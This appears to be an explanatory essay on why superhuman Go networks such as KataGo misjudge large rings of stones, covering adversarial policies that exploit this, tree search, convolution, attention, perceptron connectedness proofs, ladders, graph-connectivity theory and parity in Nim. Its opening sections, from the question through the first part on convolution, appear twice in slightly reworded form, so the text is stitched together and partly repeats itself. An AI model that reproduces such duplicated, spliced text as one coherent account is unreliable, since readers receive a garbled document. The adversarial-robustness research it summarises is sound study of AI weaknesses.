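# Do game-playing networks have blind spots built into their architecture?

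## The question, and the Go and networks behind it

Go is a two-player board game about surrounding territory, and since the late 2010s computer programs have played it better than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, at a superhuman setting. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It is otherwise a poor player, and ranked with novices over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that amateurs can defend against such attacks virtually every time. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst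 cases".

A program of that strength might misjudge a ring because of its neural network's design. Most Go programs have used convolution, which combines each point of the board with its near neighbours. The cause might instead be the network's training games, in which large rings in danger hardly ever occur, or the design and the games together. The cause determines whether the fix is a different network, different training games, or a bigger network of the same kind.

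### Groups, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing a black or white stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19 (361 points). Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. At the end, the player with more stones and surrounded points wins.

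KataGo trains on variants of a rule set that Tromp and Taylor wrote down in ten lines in *The game of Go*. A stone "reaches" an empty point if a path of adjacent stones of its own colour leads there, and stones that reach no empty point are captured. The path can have any length, so the fate of a stone in one corner may depend on an empty point in the opposite corner. A move first removes enemy stones that reach no empty point, then any of the player's own that still reach none.

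An eye is an empty point or small area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played to fill one while the other is open is either illegal or, under some rules, removed at once. If two neighbouring groups of opposite colours each lack two eyes and can't escape, they are in a capturing race. The simplest races depend only on how many liberties each group has and who moves first. If both have four, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five beats a group with four even if it moves second. An error of one or two liberties is therefore enough to lose a race, and with it perhaps forty stones.

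A group is cyclic if it forms a large closed ring, usually around enemy stones. Most groups branch like a tree, so a path along the stones that never turns back reaches a dead end, but in a ring it returns to its start.

In a small example on a nine-by-nine board, sixteen black stones form a square ring five points wide in the middle of the board. White has stones on eight of the nine points inside, and the ninth, in a corner, is empty. White also holds the twenty points that touch the ring from outside. The empty point is now the only liberty for both the ring and the eight white stones inside it. If it is Black's turn, a stone there captures all eight and leaves the ring ample room for two eyes. If Black plays elsewhere, White takes the point. That stone fills the last liberty of both groups, but the opponent's stones are removed first, so Black loses all sixteen.

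If the corner stone opposite the empty point is white instead of black, the other fifteen black stones still form one group, connected through the rest of the ring, with the same liberty. The enclosed white stones are still shut in, since the new white stone touches them only diagonally. The right move is the same, and the position looks much the same to a human, but the black group now has two ends. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ in roughly this way, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

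Real games are harder than the example. KataGo receives liberty counts, computed by ordinary code, as an extra input, and the fatal mistake usually comes well before the ring is down to its last liberty. In 25 lost games that Wang and colleagues sampled, KataGo's last chance to save itself came on average about six moves before the capture, compared with about eight in 25 more lost games where it had searched far more deeply.

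### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in Go without studying any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which uses the same method with many changes for efficiency. KataGo's neural network takes in a board position. Its two main outputs are a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win.

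The program does not simply play the policy's favourite. It grows a tree of possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search, one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total passes through all the moves at this step) ÷ (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of everything searched so far beyond move c, P(c) is its policy probability, and N(c) is the number of passes already sent through it. The left part favours moves that have turned out well, and the right part favours moves with a high policy probability and few passes. Suppose 80 of the first 100 passes went through a move with a policy probability of 60%. The right part is now about 0.08 for that move and 0.11 for an untried move with a policy probability of only 1%, so if their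 left parts are equal, the search tries the unlikely move next. When a pass leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the path. The number of times it does this per move is the number of visits, the usual measure of how much a program searches. Wang and colleagues put KataGo without search at the level of a weak professional and estimated that it becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

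Search has a limited ability to correct the network's misjudgements, because the same network supplies every evaluation in the tree except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe until a move or two before the capture, the averaged evaluations stay wrong until the search has followed enough lines that far. A low policy probability for the saving move slows the correction further.

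The network learns through self-play: the program plays games against itself, choosing moves by search, and stores the positions. Training then moves the policy towards the search's distribution of passes across the possible moves, which is usually better than the policy's first guess, and moves the value towards the game's actual result. The improved network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. Wu's main run lasted 19 days, used at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

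Some details of this loop matter for rare positions. The value output gets one noisy win-or-loss result per game, which does not show where on the board the loser went wrong. Wu therefore had KataGo also predict who will own each point at the end, so that a mistake about one region produces a correction for that region. The program also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, to make unexpected moves possible. The noise helps the program find a good move it had underrated, but it does much less to produce a fifty-move plan in which every step looks pointless until the last few. A plan to encircle a ring can look like that to a network that rates the ring as safe.

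### What convolution, pooling and attention can do

Most strong Go programs have used convolutional networks. The 2021 paper *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* describes the standard design as a single residual network of 20 or 40 blocks with 256 planes, which outputs both policy and value.

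## The question, and the Go and networks behind it

Go is a two-player board game about surrounding territory. Computer programs have played it better than any human since the late 2010s, but they have an odd weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but ranked with novices over more than 2,300 games on a public server. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an amateur can defend against such attacks almost every time. According to Scientific American, KataGo's creator, David Wu, has called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman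 in the worst cases".

A program of that strength might misjudge a ring because of the design of its neural network. Most Go programs have used convolution, which combines each point of the board with its near neighbours. The mistake might instead come from the games the network trains on, where large rings in danger hardly ever occur, or from the design and the games together. The cause determines whether fixing the mistake would take a different network, different training games, or simply a bigger network of the same kind.

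### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, players take turns placing a black or white stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, which makes 361 points. A stone stays where it is placed unless it is captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. At the end, the player with more stones and surrounded points wins.

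KataGo trains on variants of a rule set that Tromp and Taylor wrote down in ten lines in *The game of Go*. Under these rules, a stone "reaches" an empty point if a path of adjacent stones of its own colour leads there, and stones that reach no empty point are captured. The path can have any length, so whether a stone in one corner is captured may depend on an empty point in the opposite corner. A move first removes enemy stones that reach no empty point, then the player's own.

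An eye is an empty point or small area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other stays open. Two neighbouring groups of opposite colours are in a capturing race if neither has two eyes or a way to escape. The simplest races are decided by counting liberties. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five beats a group with four regardless of who moves first. An error of one or two liberties is therefore enough to lose a race and perhaps forty stones.

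A group is cyclic if it forms a large closed ring, usually around enemy stones. Most groups branch like a tree, so a path along the stones that never turns back reaches a dead end, whereas a path around a ring returns to its start.

In a small example on a nine-by-nine board, sixteen black stones outline a square five points wide in the middle. White has stones on eight of the nine points inside, and the ninth, in a corner of the enclosed area, is empty. White also holds the twenty points that touch the ring from outside. The empty point is therefore the only liberty of both the black ring and the eight white stones inside it. If it is Black's turn, a stone there captures all eight and leaves the ring ample room for two eyes. If Black plays elsewhere, White takes the point. That stone fills the last liberty of both groups, but the opponent's stones are removed first, so Black loses all sixteen.

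If the corner stone opposite the empty point is white instead of black, the ring's other fifteen black stones still form one group, connected around the rest of the ring, with the same liberty. The new white stone touches the enclosed white stones only diagonally, so they are still shut in. The right move is the same, and the position is much the same to a human, but the black group now has two ends. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ in about this way, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in a pair very differently.

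Real games are harder than the example. Ordinary code computes liberty counts and gives them to KataGo as an extra input, and the fatal mistake usually comes well before the ring is down to its last liberty. In 25 lost games that Wang and colleagues sampled, KataGo's last chance to save itself came on average about six moves before the capture. In another 25, where KataGo had searched far more deeply, the average was about eight moves.

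### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

In 2017 DeepMind showed with AlphaGo Zero that a program could reach superhuman strength in Go without studying any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which uses the same method with many changes for efficiency. KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives the probability of each possible next move, and the value is an estimate of who will win.

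The program does not simply play the policy's favourite. It grows a tree of possible continuations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search, one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total passes through all the moves at this step) ÷ (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of everything searched so far beyond move c, P(c) is the move's policy probability, and N(c) is the number of passes sent through it. The left part favours moves that have turned out well, and the right part favours moves that the policy rates highly but that have been searched little. Suppose 80 of the first 100 passes went through a move with a policy probability of 60%. The right part for that move has shrunk to about 0.08. For an untried move with a policy probability of only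 1%, it is now 0.11, so if V is the same for both moves, the search tries the untried move next.

When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the way. Each of these steps is called a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

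Search has a limited ability to correct the network's misjudgements, because the same network supplies every value in the tree except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe until a move or two before the capture, the averages stay wrong until the search has followed enough lines that far. A low policy probability for the saving move delays the correction further.

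The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays games against itself, choosing moves by search, and stores the positions. Training moves the policy towards the share of search passes each move received, which is usually better than the policy's first guess, and trains the value to predict the actual winner. The improved network then plays the next batch of games, and the process repeats. Wu's main run lasted 19 days, used at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

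In this loop, the value output gets only one noisy win-or-loss result per game, which does not show where on the board the loser went wrong. Wu therefore had KataGo also predict who will own each point at the end, so that a mistake about one region produces a correction for that region. To make unexpected moves possible, the program mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the policy at the start of each search. The noise helps it find a single good move it had underrated, but probably does much less to produce a fifty-move plan in which every step looks pointless until the last few. Encircling a ring is such a plan for a network that rates the ring as safe.

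### What convolution, pooling and attention can do

According to *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), Go programs have usually used a convolutional network with 20 or 40 residual blocks and 256 channels. Each point on the board has a list of numbers, one per channel. A 3×3 convolution computes a new list for a point from the nine lists in the 3×3 square around it, using weights set in training. The weights are the same at every point, so a pattern learnt in one corner works in all the others. With 256 channels in and out, a layer has 9 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. A residual block typically runs two such layers and adds their output to the block's input. The block then only has to learn a correction, and earlier information can pass through unchanged, which makes very deep networks trainable.

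After one 3×3 layer, the value at a point depends on its neighbours up to one row and one column away. A second layer combines nine such neighbourhoods, extending the reach to two rows and two columns, and each further layer adds one more of each. After L layers, the value at a point depends on a square 2L + 1 points wide, called its receptive field. Opposite corners of a 19×19 board are 18 rows and 18 columns apart. Because the 3×3 window includes the diagonals, information can move one row and one column per layer, so it takes at least 18 layers to get from corner to corner. A network of 20 blocks has about 40 layers, more than twice that number.

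The whole board is within range for a modern Go network, but liberties depend on connection, which runs along the stones. A ring that outlines a square eleven points wide has 40 stones, and the two farthest apart are 20 steps away along the ring. A group that snakes over the whole board can be 199 stones long. If a network passes liberty information from stone to stone, one step per layer, 40 layers are plenty for the ring but far too few for the snake. A network doesn't have to work that way, though. With enough channels, it could in principle gather information about the whole board at one point and calculate the liberties there.

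In a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, Wu compared convolution to a game of telephone, in which each point can send information only to its neighbours. He added that the layers share no weights, so the network must learn each step separately. An ordinary program would trace a group by repeating one short loop as often as necessary. Wu thought small rings were still no problem, because the eight stones around a single empty point fit into the view of very few layers and are common in the training games.

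KataGo's networks can also bypass the relay through global pooling, which Wu added in two or three of the blocks and in both main outputs. For some of the channels, it computes the average over the whole board, the same average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. In the blocks, a further layer turns these figures into one number per channel, which the network adds at every point. This gives each point a summary of the whole board in one step, which is useful for estimating who is ahead. But because the summary has no coordinates, it could indicate that there is a ring somewhere, if earlier layers have detected one, but cannot by itself show which stones belong to which group.

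An attention layer computes a query, a key and a content list for each point. It multiplies the query of one point by the keys of all 361 points, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and gives the point the weighted sum of their content lists. Each of the 361 × 361 pairs, about 130,000, gets its own weight. These weights depend on the current board position, whereas those of a convolution stay fixed once training ends. A network built from such layers is a transformer, and one that works on an image or a board is a vision transformer.

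Attention lets information pass directly between two corners of the board in a single layer. The network still has to determine, from the stones in between, whether two black stones at opposite ends of the board belong to the same group. Only experiments can settle whether a transformer trained on Go does this better than a convolutional network.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Many different rules can fit the same training games. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and its training method to learn some of these rules before others. In the discussion to which Wu contributed, one commenter gave a possible example, using two rules for counting a group's liberties. One counts each empty point next to the group once. The other starts from a stone, counts the empty points beside it, and adds the totals from neighbouring stones, without turning back. The two rules can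 agree on a group shaped like a tree, but on a ring the running total goes round and counts the same liberties again. The running total is easier to compute because it needs no record of which points it has already counted, and ordinary games contain little that would show it to be wrong.

From here there are three ways to explain the failure on rings.

A representation limit means that no setting of the network's weights computes the right answer. This might happen if the network has too few layers for the steps required, as the snake of 199 stones suggests. In that case, adding layers should let the network handle larger rings, but it would still fail on rings beyond some size. Extra training positions should help little, since the network could at best memorise the shapes in them. A different architecture should fix the problem if it can do the computation.

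With a learning bias, correct weights exist, but training produces a simpler rule that fails on rare cases. The running total would be such a rule. A larger network has more room for the correct rule, but training still doesn't strongly favor it, so the gain from size should be small or slow. Training on positions in which the simple rule loses games should help, though perhaps unevenly, if the network learns exceptions to its old rule before it learns a new one. With another architecture, a different rule might be easiest to learn, and then the failure should disappear or take another form.

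A coverage gap means that the positions that would correct the mistake rarely occur in training. Wu guessed that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. If the guess holds for those games, at most about 57,000 of them contained such a ring, and in many of those neither player may have attacked it. If the coverage gap is the whole explanation, a larger network or a new architecture should make the same mistake when its training games lack these positions, and adding them should fix it.

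| Explanation | Enlarge the network | Add the missing positions | Change the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation limit | Failure moves to larger or longer groups | Little gain beyond memorised shapes | Cure, if the new design can compute the answer |
| Learning bias | Small or slow gain | Gain, possibly in patches | Failure vanishes or changes form, unless the new design shares the bias |
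| Coverage gap | No real gain | Cure, if the positions are varied enough | No real gain while the games stay the same |

The explanations can combine, especially a learning bias and a coverage gap. A preference for the simpler rule does harm only where the training games contain no counterexample, and missing positions matter only if the network fills the gap with a wrong rule. When both are involved, changing either could help, and it makes little sense to single out one as the real cause.

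Self-play is one source of coverage gaps, and it can also keep them open. Both players use the same network, so if it rates an endangered ring as safe, the owner does not defend the ring and the opponent does not attack it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the result goes into training as evidence that the ring was safe. Tseng and colleagues suspect a similar problem, that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck. Wang and colleagues note, however, that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The proofs do not cover real training runs, which play a finite number of games and learn from them imperfectly.

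Some results would be ambiguous even with the table. If a transformer trained by self-play also fails on rings, convolution is not necessary for the failure, but the cause could be a coverage gap or a learning bias that both architectures share. If the transformer does better, the reason may be its size or its training games, which differ from the convolutional network's if each network plays its own. If training on extra positions fixes the failure on rings in the training set but not on new ones, the network may have learnt too narrow a rule, or the set may have been too small.

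A defense also has to hold against adaptive attacks, which are trained, from scratch or from an existing attack, against the defended program itself. A program may beat every attack it has trained on and still lose to one of these. Tseng and colleagues propose a demanding standard, which they call human robustness. In their test, an imaginary all-knowing observer may, at any moment in a game, hand the program's decision to a human of ordinary skill who has no hindsight. The program is human-robust if there is no moment at which the human would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. In the nine-by-nine example, a program that leaves the inside point to White fails this test, since most beginners would have taken it.

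## Connectedness and ladders, before 2022

Researchers knew long before the attacks on KataGo that networks which combine local evidence have trouble deciding whether distant points are connected. The first proofs date from the 1960s and are about a machine much simpler than a Go program.

### From perceptrons to Pathfinder

The perceptron, a neural network from the late 1950s, answers a yes-or-no question about an image. Each of its detectors examines part of the image and outputs yes or no. The perceptron adds up the weights of the detectors that output yes, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers already knew that training would find suitable weights whenever they existed, so Minsky and Papert (1967) asked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* for which properties of a figure such weights exist.

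Detectors that examine three points each are enough to determine whether a figure is convex, because a figure fails to be convex if two of its points have a midpoint outside it. But in *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to determine whether figures of every size are connected. They also gave a short proof that detectors that each cover a small circle cannot determine this.

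That proof needs only four figures. One way to draw them starts with three long parallel lines. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and another stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go to the top line, the top and middle lines form a closed loop and the bottom line is separate. Moving either stroke to the bottom line makes the figure a connected S or its mirror image. Moving both disconnects the figure again, leaving the top line separate.

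Suppose the perceptron answers "connected" when its total is above 0, and the first figure scores −1. Moving the left stroke alone must then add more than 1, and so must moving the right stroke alone. The lines are so long that no detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes adds both amounts. The last figure therefore scores more than 1 and the perceptron wrongly classes it as connected, so no choice of weights gets every figure right.

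This is a representation limit in the strict sense, but it applies only to a network with one layer of local detectors followed by one weighted sum. A second layer could combine the detectors' outputs from the two ends, and a Go network has dozens of layers. Minsky and Papert also fix the size of the detectors before drawing figures several times as long. A Go board has a fixed size, so a designer could make the detectors as wide as the board.

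Half a century later, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, tested whether deeper convolutional networks learn to follow a long curve. Each image in their task, Pathfinder, is 150×150 pixels and shows two long dashed curves, many shorter distractor curves, and two small circles. The network must decide whether the circles mark the two ends of one curve or lie on different curves. The task had three sets of a million images each, one with curves of 6 dashes, one with 9 and one with 14. Each network was trained on 900,000 images from one set and tested on the other 100,000.

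All the networks had the same input and output stages. Those with a single convolutional layer in between did best on the 6-dash set and no better than chance on the 9- and 14-dash sets. Most three-layer networks learnt the 9-dash set but made little progress on the 14-dash set. Only the five-layer network with the largest windows, 20×20 pixels, came close to solving the 14-dash set, and it learnt slowly. Adding a non-local operation, a relative of attention that lets distant points interact directly, made no clear difference.

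Of three much deeper residual networks, with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the deepest solved the task. In the standard design, even the 18-layer network has a receptive field of 435 pixels, almost three times the width of the image, so it failed even though the whole curve was in range. Three networks designed to label every pixel of an image also reached high accuracy at all three lengths, with a base of only 13 convolutional layers plus further layers to restore the detail. Too few layers therefore can't be the whole reason the 50-layer network failed.

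Missing examples are not a good explanation either, since every training image was about connection. A learning bias fits better, because some convolutional designs can represent a good rule, but others with more layers do not learn one from the same training data. However, Pathfinder differs from Go in that its curves have gaps between the dashes, whereas the stones of a group touch. A standard Go network also keeps every board point separate throughout instead of shrinking the image.

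Linsley and colleagues also built a recurrent layer, which applies the same weights in successive rounds. One such layer came close to perfect accuracy at every curve length, with about a thousandth of the parameters of the 152-layer network. It needed more rounds to follow longer curves: four for 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14.

### Seeing a chain and tracing it

A network can take in the whole board and still have too few steps to follow a long chain of stones, as a 60-stone example shows. Black fills the first, third and sixth rows of a 19×19 board with 57 stones. One more stone joins the first row to the third at the right edge, and two join the third row to the sixth at the left edge. The chain runs from the top left corner to the right edge of the sixth row.

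Those two ends are 18 columns and five rows apart, so after 18 layers of 3×3 convolution, each lies within the other's receptive field. But along the stones, they are 59 steps apart. If every layer passes information from one stone to the next, it takes 59 layers to get from end to end, or 55 if it moves diagonally at the corners, so a 40-layer network is too shallow.

The network is deep enough for a simpler task, detecting near the middle of a group that its two ends are connected, because messages from both ends meet there after about 30 layers. The remaining ten layers are too few to pass this information back along the stones, though global pooling could spread a summary over the board. The shortage of layers limits only the stone-by-stone relay, so proving a limit on the network itself would require ruling out every other method.

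### Ladders

Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons. A ladder is a way of capturing stones by threatening them on every move, and a stone on the far side of the board can decide whether it works. Suppose Black has just played to the right of a white stone. Black already has stones to its left, below it, and diagonally to its upper left, so its one remaining liberty is the point above. The play then runs as follows:

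1. White extends upwards. The group now has two liberties, one straight ahead and one to the right.
2. Black blocks straight ahead, which leaves the liberty on the right.
3. White turns right and again has two liberties, one straight ahead and one above.
4. Black blocks straight ahead again, which leaves only the point above.

White extends upwards again, and the pattern repeats one row higher and one column further right, forming a diagonal staircase of stones. At the edge of the board, White's next stone gains one liberty instead of two, and Black fills it and captures the whole group. But if a white stone already lies in the path, White connects to it, gains extra liberties and escapes. Black is then in trouble, because White can attack two of the blocking stones scattered along the staircase at once.

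Each diagonal step takes four moves, so a ladder across 15 rows lasts about 60 moves. A human can follow the diagonal and check for stones in the way, without imagining each move. A convolutional network could in principle do something similar, passing information about a stone 15 rows away back along the diagonal in about 15 layers.

Learning to do so is a separate problem. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, which has a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels. An early version won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The main version then trained on about 20 million self-play games, without hand-coded information about ladders. The team collected 100 ladder positions and measured how often the program made a mistake in them at different stages of training.

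The mistake rate fluctuated widely. The learning rate sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after the team lowered it, and later recovered. Mistakes remained late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues conclude that the program "never fully mastered" ladders. They also cite DeepMind's earlier observation that AlphaGo Zero learnt ladders very late.

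Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise particular situations instead. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't test it, because the team didn't try another architecture or a training set with more ladders. A shortage of examples in the training data could also contribute. Strong players seldom play out a ladder they can see will fail, so the full staircase may be rare in their games even though the threat of one is common. Later work on ResTNet, which combines convolution and attention, examined ladder recognition again.

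In a 2025 survey of the problem, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* lists ELF's ladder mistakes and the attacks on KataGo as imperfections of superhuman programs.

The paper is mainly about solvers that work out exactly whether a group lives, and their answers give a firm standard for judging game-playing programs. Of the two weaknesses it lists, a ladder requires the program to foresee a long sequence of moves, while a ring's connection is already complete on the board.

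KataGo avoids much of the ladder problem by having ordinary code read ladders for it. According to Wu, the network receives 18 yes-or-no inputs for each point on the board. Three of these mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, now or in either of the two previous positions, and another marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Three others mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, and two mark areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again.

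Wu measured the benefit by training a version for about two days without these extras and without two small rules about passing. It reached an Elo rating of 1168, compared with 1329 for the full version. A gap of that size means the stronger player wins about 72% of games. The reduced version took about 1.55 times as long as the full version to reach 1168.

This patch is consistent with all three explanations. When ordinary code supplies the answer, it doesn't matter whether the network could compute it, training favours the right rule, or the games contain enough examples. The comparison doesn't distinguish between them either, because it removed all the extras at once and measured general strength, which depends little on rare positions. It does show that a network can learn to play well without the extras, though more slowly.

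The inputs are also incomplete. The liberty counts stop at three, so they are the same for a group with five liberties as for one with eight, although the difference could decide a capturing race. The ladder code covers only captures in which the attacker threatens the group on every move, so the network still has to count the liberties itself for a ring that will lose a slower race.

### What fixed-depth networks can compute

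Computer scientists study the general problem as graph connectivity. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between some of them, called edges. For a Go position, each stone is a vertex, and an edge joins any two stones of the same colour on neighbouring board points. The task is to decide whether a path of edges connects two given vertices.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this for graphs of every size, if some widely held conjectures of complexity theory are true. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

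Their method doubles the length of the paths it covers in each round. It starts with a table of all pairs of vertices and marks those joined by an edge. The first round also marks a pair if some third vertex links the two, which covers paths of up to two steps. Repeating this with the new table covers four steps, then eight, and so on. Six rounds cover up to 64 steps, enough for the 59 steps between the ends of the 60-stone chain.

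Each round takes two layers, and preparation and output take 18 more. For a graph of n vertices, the construction therefore needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 30 layers for 60 stones and 36 for all 361 board points.

The conditions are far from those of a Go program. The transformer receives the complete table of edges as input, along with n³ blank positions as working space, or about 47 million for 361 vertices. The proof also uses an idealised form of attention, which falls entirely on the best-matching positions, and it establishes only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal did train transformers to check how depth matters in practice, but on a different task, tracking a long series of permutations.

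Attention helps here because it can skip steps along a path. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers with graph networks that pass messages only along edges. These graph networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, much faster than a logarithm. Relaying information stone by stone has a similar limitation, although a convolutional network can also send information across empty points.

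None of these theorems proves a representation limit for Go. The negative result for transformers is that a network of fixed depth must fail on some sufficiently large graph, but a Go board has only 361 points. There are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², ways to fill it with black stones, white stones and gaps. A large enough network could in principle store the right answer for each, though no one could build it. Arguments about graphs of unlimited size therefore cannot establish a limit for a fixed board. That would take a proof about networks of KataGo's actual depth and width.

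Even where suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the length of the paths covered, so two layers handle paths of up to nine steps and four layers handle 81. The team also trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices. These were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten vertices. The longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which two layers can cover, so a lack of layers did not cause the failure.

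The networks had learnt the shortcut of treating two vertices as connected if both had many edges. In the simplified model, Ye and colleagues prove that training examples with paths too long for the network strengthen this shortcut, while examples within its range favour the correct method. A graph that harms the training of a shallow network can therefore help a deeper one, which can handle longer paths. Leaving out the overlong examples also helped standard transformers learn the correct method.

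However, transformers with more layers also failed on the separate chains in the first experiment. By the formula for the simplified model, three layers can handle paths of up to 27 steps, and a path in a 20-vertex graph never needs more than 19. Examples with paths too long for the network therefore can't fully explain why the deeper networks still learnt the shortcut.

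## Nim and the problem of parity, from 2022

In most Go positions nobody can prove which move is best, so it is hard to measure how often a network goes wrong. Nim is a much simpler game with a short formula for perfect play, so researchers can check a network's answer in any position. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In a message that Mossakowski (2017) quotes in *AI Challenge*, Joe Shipman proposed Nim as a test for self-play programs, because the right move depends on the whole board and a small change anywhere can alter it.

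### The nim-sum

To find the right move, a player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. A column with an odd number of 1s gets a 1, and a column with an even number gets a 0. The result is the nim-sum, and the operation is known as XOR. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

011 XOR 100 XOR 101 = 010

Whenever the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can force a win by making it zero. Here only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 changes 011 to 001, which makes the nim-sum 000. No other move wins, because flipping the middle digit of another heap would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and players can't add counters.

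The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap. If the nim-sum is zero, any move makes at least one column odd. If it isn't zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and flipping that heap's digits in the odd columns makes the heap smaller, which is a legal move. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so again after every reply. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so that player takes the last counter.

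Finding whether the number of 1s in each column is odd or even is a parity problem. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) isolates this problem with a simple family of boards. One heap has two counters, and every other heap has one counter or none. The only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd. If one of 100 places for single counters is covered, and is equally likely to be full or empty, the other 99 give no information about the right move.

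Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to reduce the error slightly. Parity is a problem for this method because a rule that uses only some of the bits is no better than guessing, so there is little partial progress to build on.

### Self-play with five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The figures here come from the final version, published later in the journal *Machine Learning*. The smallest game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The next game added a heap of 11, and the largest also added one of 13.

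Their network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory. A single layer of 128 units fed both the policy and the value. The input had a 1 for each remaining counter, a 0 for each counter removed, and a −1 between heaps. Training ran for about 500 rounds, with 100 self-play games collected for each update of the network.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | Policy: how often its top move wins | Value: accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "winning" |
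|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 40%, well above random | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Smaller lead over random | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Close to random | About 50% | 93.6% |

The last column is calculated from the nim-sum formula, with every position weighted equally. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losing for the player to move, so a network that classified every position as winning would match the value network's 90%. The value figures are therefore weak evidence that the network learnt the rule on five heaps but not on seven. The policy figures are more informative, because no fixed move is right in most positions.

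Individual positions show how narrowly the network had learned Nim. At the start of the five-heap game, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy gave that move a probability of 97.9%. If the heap of 7 shrinks to 5, the winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Search didn't correct the error, with only around nine of about 4.2 million visits going to the winning move. In one six-heap position, where the policy gave its preferred losing move a lower probability, search found the winning move within 65,536 visits. The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, and search found none of them in 4.2 million visits.

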